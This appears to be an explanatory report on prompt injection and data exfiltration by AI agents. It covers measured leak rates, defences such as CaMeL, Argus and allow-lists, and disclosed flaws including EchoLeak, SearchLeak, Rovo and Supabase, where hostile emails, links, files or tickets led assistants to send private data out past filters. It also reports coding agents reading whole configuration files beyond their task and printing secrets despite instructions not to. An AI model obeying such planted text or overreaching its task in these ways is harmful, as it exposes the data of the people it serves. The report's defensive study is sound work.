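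The hostile text has no effect until a privileged user asks an ordinary question that retrieves it. If the attack works, the database agent uses that user's rights to read numbers from the private table, and the email agent sends them to the attacker. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The agents never change the database, so a read-only account would not have prevented the attack.

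The researchers ran 3,000 tests on each of five models from 2025. GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once in every 4 to 9 questions, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the range was 9 to 20 questions, and for GPT-4.1 it was 17 to 56. o4-mini leaked once in its 3,000 tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Claude Sonnet 4 did less well in other arrangements. When it coordinated agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the system leaked about once in 6 to 16 questions, because the weaker model paraphrased the hostile text and it no longer looked suspicious. In another version, the researchers removed the email agent and changed the attack's aim to copying the private numbers into the public table. A system that ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4 then leaked between once in 78 and once in 500 questions. A read-only account would have stopped this attack.

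### Why models follow text they should only read

To test whether these leaks happen because the attack persuades a model to break its confidentiality rule, Rahman and Kim removed the rule. GPT-4o still ignored every openly worded attack, and its leak rate for the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. That is within normal variation, since another run of the same test with the rule in place gave 40%, so the rule had almost no effect. Rahman and Kim conclude that GPT-4o confused data with instructions, treating what it read on the page as part of its task.

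Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this confusion inside the models. Developers mark each part of a model's context with its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model to follow the user's instructions but treat a tool's output as information. Ye and colleagues put identical passages of web text inside different markers, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

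The researchers then applied the classifier to real conversations in which they had marked users' messages as tool output. The classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the model. The models had identified the speaker mainly by how the text sounded rather than by the markers.

This confusion also predicted leaks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the hostile command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% of the time where it registered most strongly. The researchers measured the confusion before the model wrote anything, so the leak could not have caused it. The surrounding text may have influenced the model in other ways too, and the classifier covered only four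 open-weight models of moderate size.

Ye and colleagues argue that models resist familiar attacks because they learned in training to recognise those attacks, rather than to track where text came from. This would explain why GPT-4o ignored every openly worded attack but leaked data every time when the attack used a different wording.

### Injection rates for newer models

Companies publish more recent results in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany a new model. The companies measure different things, so their figures cannot be ranked against each other.

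Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does, succeeded against it 0.41% of the time on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, achieved the best result up to then on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Fable 5 is now two versions out of date, because Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

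A model that resists attacks when coding may be more vulnerable in other settings. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against a later Claude model working in web browsers without safeguards.

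On a robustness score used by OpenAI, where higher is better, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat notes that this test used known attacks on one type of system, whereas Anthropic's browser test used an attacker that adapted. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content, the kind that matters for an agent with read access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

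In its model card for Gemini 3, Google says it has taken measures against prompt injection but gives no success rate for attacks, and none was found for the current Gemini 4. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the company's test method, in which an attack has to extract private details from many different conversations that the attacker has not seen. That is harder than provoking a bad answer, so this test would probably give a lower success rate than an easier one.

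Kashyap and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they ran the same attacks on four models, each controlling a computer through typed commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. Without a separate defence, the attacks succeeded in 97.3% of scenarios with GPT-5.1, 56.8% with GLM-5.2, 55.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the attacks tried to run programs or change files instead of leaking data.

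### Training and warnings

Opus 4.7's low rate suggests that a model's own resistance can prevent many attacks without making it less useful. It completed 96.8% of the ordinary tasks, close to GPT-5.1's 98.4%. Google DeepMind (2025) describes one way to train such resistance. An automated attacker generates realistic injections designed to extract sensitive information, and the developers train Gemini to ignore them and continue with the user's request. Google reports fewer successful attacks and no significant loss in performance on normal tasks.

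Trained resistance to injection may not extend to attacks unlike those in the training, so good results on one kind of attack can give false confidence about another. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to resist injection. SecAlign refused a standard attack in all 20 trials, while the ordinary model followed it in all 20. But with the reworded attacks, SecAlign leaked data in 32.5% of runs, compared with 21.2% for the ordinary model. This does not show that the training made leaks more likely, because the training did not cover agents with tools and Rahman and Kim ran each comparison only once.

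A simpler defence is to warn the model in its standing instructions or to put markers around untrusted text. In Lan and colleagues' test, a warning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 67%, markers alone made no difference, and the two together reduced it to 57%. In Kashyap and colleagues' tests, neither had much effect on GPT-5.1. Rahman and Kim stopped every leak in 120 runs by forbidding GPT-4o to pass on the secret in any form. When they replaced this ban with a list of specific prohibited actions, the agent leaked the secret in 48.8% of runs.

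The table compares defences on GPT-5.1, using Kashyap and colleagues' results. A false alarm is an alert during a task with no attack.

| Defence | What it relies on | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own resistance | 97.3% | 98.4% | n/a |
| Markers around tool output | The model heeding the markers | 97.3% | 100% | 0% |
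| Warning in the instructions | The model heeding the warning | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | A filter on incoming text | 77.8% | 100% | 20.9% |
| CaMeL | Separation and rules on data flow | 45.2% | 77.0% | 4.7% |
| Argus | Enforcement in the operating system | 38.9% | 98.2% | 0% |

### Filters

A filter can check text before it reaches the agent or after the agent tries to send it. DataSentinel uses a separate model to find and withhold hostile documents. It let through more than three-quarters of the attacks. It also raised false alarms in about a fifth of the harmless runs, though the agent still completed all its tasks. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it checks each document without information about the user's task or what the document would lead the agent to do.

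Rahman and Kim had better results with GPT-4o mini as a filter. It flagged all 80 hostile pages in their test and no clean ones, even though the same model often leaked the secret when it did the task itself. But the filter's instructions described the behaviour to look for, so Rahman and Kim treat the 100% detection rate as an upper limit. Kashyap and colleagues cite research in which reworded attacks evaded commercial filters at rates of up to 100%.

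Filters on outgoing data have a similar weakness. Rahman and Kim built one that blocked any message containing the secret, but when the attack had the model disguise the secret first, the filter reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50%. An improved filter that could undo the disguises they had anticipated stopped every leak that used them. With other disguises, a third of the runs leaked, the same share as without a filter.

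Lan and colleagues tested two outgoing filters in 30 runs each and reported no leaks. With one of the filters on, however, the agent never tried to send the data, although it had tried in every run without a defence. A filter on outgoing requests should not stop a model from making them, so something else may have differed between the tests.

### CaMeL and other separation designs

If the part of an agent that reads hostile text can't reach the private data, the model doesn't need to recognise an attack for that data to stay safe. CaMeL, published in 2025, became the best-known design of this kind. A planner works out the tool calls from the user's request without seeing any outside text. A separate reader extracts information from that text but cannot call tools. The program that carries out the plan tracks where each piece of data came from, and before each tool call it checks whether the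 rules allow the data to go where the call would send it.

Rahman and Kim tested a simpler version with only the planner and the reader, using Llama 3.1 8B. They report no leaks in 210 attacked runs, but mention one slip by the planner in 100. The agent still produced an acceptable summary for nine of ten clean pages. Summarising a page suits the design because the plan is the same whatever the page contains.

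CaMeL did worse in Kashyap and colleagues' tests, where 45.2% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 77% of ordinary tasks. About an eighth of the scenarios put the hostile text in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts, but this cannot explain most of the failures. The agent also did everything through the command line, which may have made separation harder because a single command can read a file and send it somewhere.

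The refund agent would lose some usefulness too. A planner could decide in advance to total the refunds, find the product with the largest increase and have the reader summarise its buyers' notes. But if the notes pointed to something unexpected, such as a particular courier, the plan would have no step for investigating it. Letting the notes influence the next query would make that possible, but it would also give the buyers some influence over what the agent reads.

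CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild the software that runs the agent. Several newer systems instead enforce rules in the operating system, so developers do not have to change the agent. Kashyap and colleagues describe two, ActPlane and ContractWarden. In ActPlane, the agent declares some of its own rules as it works, so hostile text can influence them. In ContractWarden, a person approves the rules for each task, which avoids this problem but takes time and requires someone to foresee what the agent will need.

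### Enforcement in the operating system

Kashyap and colleagues' own system, Argus, presented in November 2026, derives its rules from the user's request. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Argus checks these actions against the user's request. Fixed rules settle the clear cases and a small language model evaluates the rest. If an action doesn't fit the task, Argus blocks it and notifies the agent, which can then try another way. After ten blocked actions, Argus ends the session.

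Across the four models, Argus reduced the share of successful attacks by an average of 28.6 percentage points and the share of completed tasks by only 0.7 points. No attack succeeded with Claude Opus 4.7. With GLM-5.2, 36.9% of attacks still succeeded, and Argus raised false alarms in 27.9% of harmless runs.

Argus worked best against attacks that ran unexpected commands or sent stolen credentials to suspicious addresses. It did worst when the hostile text came from web pages, files or search results and led to actions that resembled normal work. In those categories, 53% to 80% of attacks succeeded with every model except Opus 4.7. This is a serious weakness for protecting data that agents can read, because an agent that leaks data may do nothing more than open files and make web requests, as it does in legitimate work.

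Argus also protects only the Linux computer it runs on. If the refund agent used a database connector on another company's server, Argus could detect the connection to that server but not the queries that the connector ran there.

### Limits on where data can go

A much simpler defence is a network rule called an *allow-list*, which names the addresses an agent may contact and blocks all others without examining the data. Lan and colleagues' agent tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs with an allow-list, and the list blocked every attempt. Rahman and Kim also report a leak rate of 0%, which follows from the rule because their attacker's address was not on the list. Rewording the attack or disguising the secret does not change what the rule blocks.

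The drawback is that the agent cannot use any address the administrator has not approved. Neither study measured how many ordinary tasks this would prevent. A research agent that has to open unfamiliar websites would be much less useful, but the refund agent needs only the database and a way to answer the analyst, so its list could be very short.

Attackers may still get data out through an approved address. Lan and colleagues mention legitimate sites that an attacker has taken over and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. A more ordinary example is the email service in Naik and colleagues' system. The numbers left through the company's own email tool, so the administrator would have had to restrict the recipients as well as the network addresses.

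### Is stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade?

Simon Willison argues that a defence that stops 95% of attacks deserves a failing grade in security. The usual reason is that an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

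A defence that stops 95% of attacks leaves *p* at 5%, and an attacker then has a better than even chance within 14 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% |

The attacker may not need to act again after planting the text, because each reading of it can be another attempt. Naik and colleagues calculate that a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose sensitive data within five days at a company of 100 people. If everyone asks one question a day, the company reaches 500 questions on the fifth day. The calculated chance of at least one leak is then 63%, and it reaches 95% after 15 days. The calculation assumes that every question retrieves the hostile text, as in the experiment. In a large database, most questions would probably not retrieve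 it.

Attempts are often not independent, however. If they were, an attacker with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would reach a 78.6% chance of breaking through Claude Opus 4.6's graphical interface by the eighth attempt, and near certainty within 200. VentureBeat reports that the breach rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th attempt, and was 57.1% with safeguards.

The likely reason is that some attacks or situations are much easier than others. If an attack always works in a fifth of situations and never works in the rest, the average chance of at least one success is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 200. When the rate differs between situations, this chance is 1 minus the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* across them. It is never higher than the formula gives for the average rate, so using a single average exaggerates the effect of repetition.

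An attacker who changes the wording between attempts can do better than the formula predicts, because they avoid repeating a wording that never works. In Rahman and Kim's test with five paraphrases, one wording chosen at random had a 52% chance of success. The formula gives 77% for two attempts and 89% for three, but the researchers calculated 82% for two different wordings and 96% for three.

These results support Willison's objection where attempts are easy to make and one leak does serious damage. Anyone can submit a refund form, for example, and a password needs to leak only once. The objection is weaker if the attacker has few chances, or if the company notices early failed attempts and blocks the attacker. Stopping 95% of attacks is also worthwhile when each leak does a small, separate harm, because it prevents most of the total harm. But a company would first need to know that the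 95% applies to its own system. GPT-4o stopped 100% of the openly worded attacks, but an attacker with three paraphrases of a working attack would still have had a 96% chance of getting the secret.

An allow-list makes *p* zero for every address it blocks, so the formula gives zero for those addresses regardless of the number of attempts. The remaining risk is in the addresses it allows, where an attacker can keep trying.

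## Data leak flaws disclosed in deployed products

Security researchers also look for leaks in products that companies already use. They normally report a flaw to the vendor and publish it once the vendor has fixed it. Such a *disclosure* is evidence that someone made the real product send out private data while the vendor's defences were running.

A disclosed flaw is not evidence that anyone was harmed, because researchers test with their own accounts and made-up data, and criminals may never have found the same flaw. Disclosures also don't show how common such flaws are, because nobody reports the products in which they looked for flaws and found none. Aim Security, Varonis and PromptArmor, which found most of the flaws below, are security companies that gain customers from alarming discoveries. Microsoft and Atlassian have fixed three of the flaws, so the evidence for those three does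 not come only from the finders.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches for relevant material and adds what it finds to a language model's context. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the search covered the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chat history, along with the organisation's internal SharePoint sites.

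Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from any outside address could make an organisation's Copilot send private data to the sender, even though only the organisation's own staff could use it. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything.

Ravia calls this a "zero-click" flaw, though it depended on someone using Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. In Ravia's more detailed account, the email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search returned the email as relevant. The question could be routine, so employees could not have protected themselves by being careful.

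The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the earlier conversation, the documents it had just retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. The context holds only some of what the employee could open, but it includes whatever Copilot selected as relevant to the question, which may be the part most useful to an attacker.

The data left through a request for an image. When an answer contains an image, the browser fetches it automatically, so the image's address can carry data out. Microsoft already used a classifier to detect hostile text, removed links to outside sites from answers, and limited image requests to a list of approved sites. The researchers got past all three defences. The image request went to an approved Microsoft service, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

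The attack only required Copilot to search and answer, so a read-only Copilot that could not change files or send messages would have leaked the same data.

#### Severity

Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public database entry for EchoLeak, lists a score of 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database.

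Under both scores, the attack is rated as easy, with no account or user action needed, a high effect on confidentiality and no effect on availability. Microsoft's rating also includes an effect beyond the component that contained the flaw and the ability to alter some data, while the US database's rating includes neither.

The formula adds a figure for how easy the attack is, 3.9 in both assessments, to a figure for its impact. The US database rates the impact at 3.6, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft rates it at 4.7, for a total of 8.6, which the formula multiplies by 1.08 because Microsoft judged that the attack reaches beyond the flawed component. The result is 9.3. Even the lower score is high for a flaw that, by the US database's assessment, changes no data.

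#### Report, fix and publication

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. The team found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then discovered related problems in May. Information Security Buzz dates the final fix to May. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish before publishing on 11 June.

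Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix, and attributed the delay partly to the time Microsoft needed to involve the right teams and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before then.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of none who were affected. On 14 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation. Microsoft's statement is the most informative of the three because the company runs the service and can examine its records, but outsiders cannot check the statement without access to those records.

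GCVE's entry also includes an automated forecast from November 2026 that gives a 7% chance of exploitation. Such forecasts are poor evidence about EchoLeak, which Microsoft had fixed well over a year earlier.

#### Was it a new kind of flaw?

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first example of a new class, the "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a note on Ravia's post, sees no need for a new term. He writes that researchers had already found the same pattern in a dozen products, and that its cause, the inability of models to take account of where text came from, was already familiar.

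Willison's reading fits the evidence better. EchoLeak stood out because the attacker needed so little and so many defences failed in one of the most widely used assistants.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends several remedies, including least privilege, stricter rules on where images can load from, and access control based on *provenance* (where a piece of text came from). Least privilege would have helped only a little, since an assistant that answers questions about an employee's email has to read that email. Provenance rules address the cause more directly, because they would prevent text in a stranger's email from directing Copilot to use internal documents. Like David C's rule, they would also block some useful work, because Copilot could not easily compare a supplier's email with an internal contract.

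### SearchLeak, a year later

On 15 June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another leak in the same product family. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft address. If the victim clicked it, Copilot treated text inside the link as a search request, searched the victim's data and sent out what it found.

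The attack could reach emails, calendar entries, and SharePoint and OneDrive files that the victim had permission to open. In the demonstration, Varonis extracted only the subject line of an email. But subject lines often contain one-time login codes, and an attacker may be able to use a code that is still valid to enter another account.

With EchoLeak, the hostile text arrived in an email, whereas with SearchLeak it arrived in a link and was treated as if the victim had typed it. This matters for defences that separate a user's instructions from outside content, such as CaMeL, which would have trusted the text in the link. A product can prevent the SearchLeak attack more simply, by asking the user to confirm a request from a link before acting on it.

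The data again left through an image request, this time through Bing. Copilot's page could load images from Bing, and Bing could fetch an image from any address it received. Microsoft had a safeguard that made images in Copilot's answers harmless, but it acted too late. Varonis recommends cleaning a model's output as the browser displays it.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, although the CVSS score was only 6.5 (medium) because the victim had to click. Changing the US database's assessment of EchoLeak to require a click also gives 6.5. The score therefore counts the click as a real obstacle, but many employees would follow a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and many link filters would let it through.

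Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE number on 4 June. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) dates the fix to early June, before Varonis published. Customers again did not have to do anything. Microsoft says it has no evidence of malicious use. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, likewise mentions no reports of active exploitation.

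Varonis had already used a similar link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. It reported that flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. EchoLeak and SearchLeak were disclosed a year apart, although The Next Web counts them and Reprompt as three disclosures in six months. The longer interval makes the repetition more striking, because Microsoft had a year after EchoLeak to look for similar routes.

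### Atlassian Rovo and the web-search setting

Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian, works across Jira, which tracks tasks and support requests, and Confluence, which holds a company's internal documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo can also draw on connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and that Atlassian's catalogue has connectors for more than 50 platforms. Like Copilot, Rovo can read what the signed-in user can read.

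PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, describes a demonstration in which a user found a guide to managing tasks, uploaded it to Rovo and asked for help organising Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide led Rovo to collect tickets and Confluence documents and send their contents to the attacker's website in a page request. Rovo did not ask for approval first. PromptArmor says the hostile text could also have come from a support ticket, a connected service or, if web search was on, a web page.

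PromptArmor found that the leak still worked when an administrator had turned off web search in Rovo for the whole organisation. The setting removed Rovo's ability to search the web but not its separate tool for opening pages, which accepted addresses that Rovo had put together itself.

PromptArmor is the only source for this finding. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Atlassian doesn't document whether the setting is meant to cover pages that Rovo opens on its own. The setting may therefore have worked as designed while giving administrators less protection than its name suggests.

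The Hacker News also objects to PromptArmor calling the leak "zero-click", because the user had to give Rovo the file and then make a request. Both are normal things to do with an assistant, but the attacker has to get the file to the user and hope the user uploads it, whereas EchoLeak needed only an email address.

#### Atlassian's response

PromptArmor reported the leak to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian assigned it a case number two days later. PromptArmor says it received no further response, despite following up on 4 June and 29 July, and published after 74 days with the flaw still open. The Hacker News found no update from PromptArmor as of 8 August, and no later report of a fix has been found.

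Atlassian did fix a separate Rovo flaw that summer. Varonis found that a link could carry instructions to Rovo, much as in SearchLeak, and named the flaw RovoBlast. One click on such a link was enough to extract a private key for a software service from a Confluence page. Bugcrowd's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* (2026) shows that Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025, paid a $6,000 reward in January and deployed a fix on 8 July 2026. Neither disclosure indicates whether that fix affects the leak through uploaded files.

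Until Atlassian confirms a fix for the file leak, customers can reduce the data at risk. Rovo is on by default for paid plans, but administrators can block it for specific apps and, on some Enterprise plans, for specific user groups. They can also disconnect outside services and narrow each user's permissions. Blocking Rovo in one Jira app may not be enough, because its search and chat remain available while any other Jira app on the same site has Rovo turned on.

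Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reports an attack on a real organisation, but The Hacker News rightly cautions that this does not rule one out.

### Supabase and the test of read-only access

Copilot and Rovo leaked data through requests to load something. In the Supabase case, data leaked through a change to the database, so this disclosure is the best test of what read-only access can do.

General Analysis set up a support system on a Supabase database and imagined a developer asking a coding agent, Cursor, to list the latest support tickets. According to the original disclosure, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, an attacker had opened a ticket instructing the agent to read a private table of integration tokens, which are keys to other services, and to add the contents "as a new message in this ticket". The agent inserted the tokens as a new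 row in the table of support messages, so the attacker could read them in the reply.

A read-only connection would have closed this channel by blocking the insertion. Supabase's documentation describes read-only mode as a setting that the user turns on. It runs the agent's queries under a database account that cannot write and disables 11 other tools that make changes, including one that publishes code.

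In read-only mode, the agent could still have read the keys, and with a web tool it could also have leaked them. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in that mode.

The agent could read the private table because it used a powerful account that was exempt from *row-level security*, the rules that determine which rows each account may see. Supabase says that these rules remain fully enforced and that its MCP server does not bypass them, but concedes that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. Using an account without access to the table of keys would have prevented this leak whether or not the agent could write, and would have protected the keys even if the agent had a web tool.

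General Analysis demonstrated a risky setup that developers could create, whereas Aim and Varonis attacked services as Microsoft ran them. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It had tried adding warnings to query results and using models to detect dangerous content, but found that these only reduced the risk. It now advises developers never to connect agents directly to a database with real customer data, and to approve each tool call themselves, though it warns that people tire of approving them.

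Willison describes a similar attack on an Atlassian MCP server, in which a hostile support ticket led an agent to post private data in a reply to the ticket, so the data again left through a write operation. Support systems are particularly exposed to this attack because strangers can both submit text and read the replies.

### Why an approved site can still receive stolen data

Mandiant also tests companies' defences by attacking them with permission. In one case, reported by Pogorelec, its testers targeted an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories and its software build and release systems. They got the assistant to accept a credential for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a website where anyone can store code. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to the testers' account. The company's controls allowed this because GitHub was on the list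 of approved sites.

The assistant only needed to read the internal repositories, so giving it read-only access to them would not have helped. It wrote to the testers' repository, where they had given it permission to write. The company could have stopped the transfer by limiting the assistant to its own GitHub accounts or by preventing it from using credentials supplied in a conversation.

In laboratory tests, allow-lists blocked every attempt to contact an attacker's server, because the server was not on the list. The attackers' servers were not on Microsoft's list either, but two approved services passed the data on. A list can therefore fail in two different ways:

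- **An approved service forwards requests.** In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser contacted only approved Microsoft services. The service then made a second request to the attacker's server, which the browser's rules did not cover.
- **An approved site has many account holders.** GitHub did not forward anything in Mandiant's test. The data stayed on the approved site, in an account that belonged to someone else.

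Administrators can deal with the first problem by removing from their lists any service that fetches addresses supplied by users. Varonis recommends reviewing lists for such services, but it is hard to find them all on a long list. Microsoft's list of image sources, as Ravia reproduced it in 2025, had almost 30 entries, and several covered every address under a domain. Bing was already on the list, so closing the route used in EchoLeak left another one open, and Varonis showed a year later that data could leave through it.

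The second problem calls for a rule about who may receive the data, since the site's name does not identify the recipient. The same is true of file-sharing sites, cloud storage and email services. If the shop let the refund agent use a file-sharing site for its reports, an attacker with an account there might be able to receive them too.

A list also has to cover every tool that can make a request. Rovo's web-search setting failed because it controlled one tool while another could still open pages. An organisation that runs the agent itself can cover all the tools with one rule at the edge of its network. Rovo runs on Atlassian's cloud service, so its requests would probably never pass through a customer's firewall, and the customer has to rely on Atlassian's settings.

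Allow-lists are still useful because they force an attacker to find a forwarding service or a shared site on the list. A short list like the refund agent's may contain neither, but an assistant that works with code on GitHub has to allow GitHub, which is a shared site.

### The cases compared

The table includes both Rovo flaws. In the last column, "none known" means the vendor or a public agency said it found no evidence of attacks, and "none reported" means only that the available accounts contain no mention of attacks.

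| Case | Data reached | Source of hostile text | Outbound channel | User action needed | Fix | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Emails, files and chats in Copilot's context | Email from a stranger | Image request through an approved Microsoft service | Ordinary question to Copilot | Microsoft's servers, by June 2025 | None known |
| SearchLeak | Emails, calendar and files open to the user | Link | Image request through Bing | One click | Microsoft's servers, June 2026 | None known |
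| Rovo, uploaded file | Jira, Confluence and connected services | File from outside | Request for a web page | Upload and ordinary request | None confirmed | None reported |
| Rovo, link | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Link | Web request | One click | Atlassian's servers, July 2026 | None reported |
| Supabase | Private table of keys | Support ticket | New message in the ticket | Request to list tickets | Read-only setting, which users must turn on | None reported |
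| Mandiant's test | Internal code repositories | Testers' messages | Copy to an outside GitHub account | None described | None described | Authorised test only |

Removing write permission from the data source would have closed the outbound channel only in the Supabase case. In the four Copilot and Rovo flaws, the data left through a request to load an image or a page.

User training would also have achieved little. EchoLeak, the Rovo file leak and the Supabase attack relied on people using an assistant as intended. Victims of the two link attacks could have suspected the links, but these led to the vendor's own product.

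Copilot and Rovo could expose only data that the user already had permission to see, but that limit protects an organisation well only if its users' permissions are narrow.

The lack of reported attacks is more reassuring for Copilot than for Rovo, because Microsoft has said publicly that it found no evidence of any. Victims would struggle to notice such a leak, and the clearest record of it may be on the attacker's server. When PromptArmor reopened the Rovo chat after its test, it found only the suggested ticket changes. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answers could omit the hostile email from their sources.

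## Unprompted leaks, surveys and incident counts

An agent can leak private data even when nobody is attacking it. It may read more than its task requires, and a password or customer record may then appear in an answer, a log or a file that other people can open.

### Reading more than the task needs

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the PC's environment variables, which are settings a computer makes available to its programs. Udinmwen also reports that the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked production passwords and HR tokens.

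An agent can pick up a password with read access alone. Configuration files often list a database's address next to its password, so an agent that reads the whole file to find the address gets the password too. A password leaked this way may not have reached a thief, but the company usually has to replace it because it can't tell who has seen it.

According to the headline, the assistant itself admitted the leak, but a model's account of what it did can be wrong. A log of the files it opened would be better evidence. The article's tags name a product from the security vendor NordLayer, which may have supplied the case.

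Halamish and Tokarev cite similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, the agent displayed API keys and other settings from a developer's local files. In another, it printed secret keys on the screen despite explicit instructions not to.

Sometimes the product copies the data without an instruction from the model. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes a researcher who recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. The product was uploading developers' entire code repositories to cloud storage, and a canary key and database password appeared unaltered in the traffic.

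### Secrets in logs and settings files

Once a secret is in an agent's context, the surrounding software may save it in several places. Hosts keep transcripts so users can resume tasks, developers keep logs to trace errors, and vendors may keep sessions to train models. Foma (2026), in a note on the blog bokonon.ai, argues that any record of what an agent saw also contains the secrets it saw.

Foma gives the example of Hermes, an agent whose export function left out passwords, logs and transcripts but included error reports. These reports held the full text of failed requests, along with the credentials that authorised them. Foma found seven such reports on one computer, each with a working credential.

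Claude Code had a related problem with its approval prompts. When a developer approves a command and tells Claude Code not to ask again, it saves the command in a settings file. Any password in the command is saved too, and becomes public if the developer publishes the project with that file in it.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these secrets. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that it found 2,539 in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords and API keys. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) lists 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in shared settings, earlier versions of files and agent chat transcripts. These total 2,282, which is 257 fewer than Smith reports.

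Another security company, Lakera, scanned about 46,500 packages in npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of these, 428 included the settings file, and 33 of the files, in 30 packages, held working credentials. That is about one in 13 of the settings files and one in 1,550 of all the packages scanned. Lakera could calculate these rates because the packages are public, but outsiders cannot scan a company's private transcripts.

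However, thieves have obtained private transcripts. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, describes one such theft. The coding company had issued an access key to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran AI models. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions from a read-only storage bucket. The copied data included records from fewer than 0.05% of users and credentials from less than 0.01% of customers.

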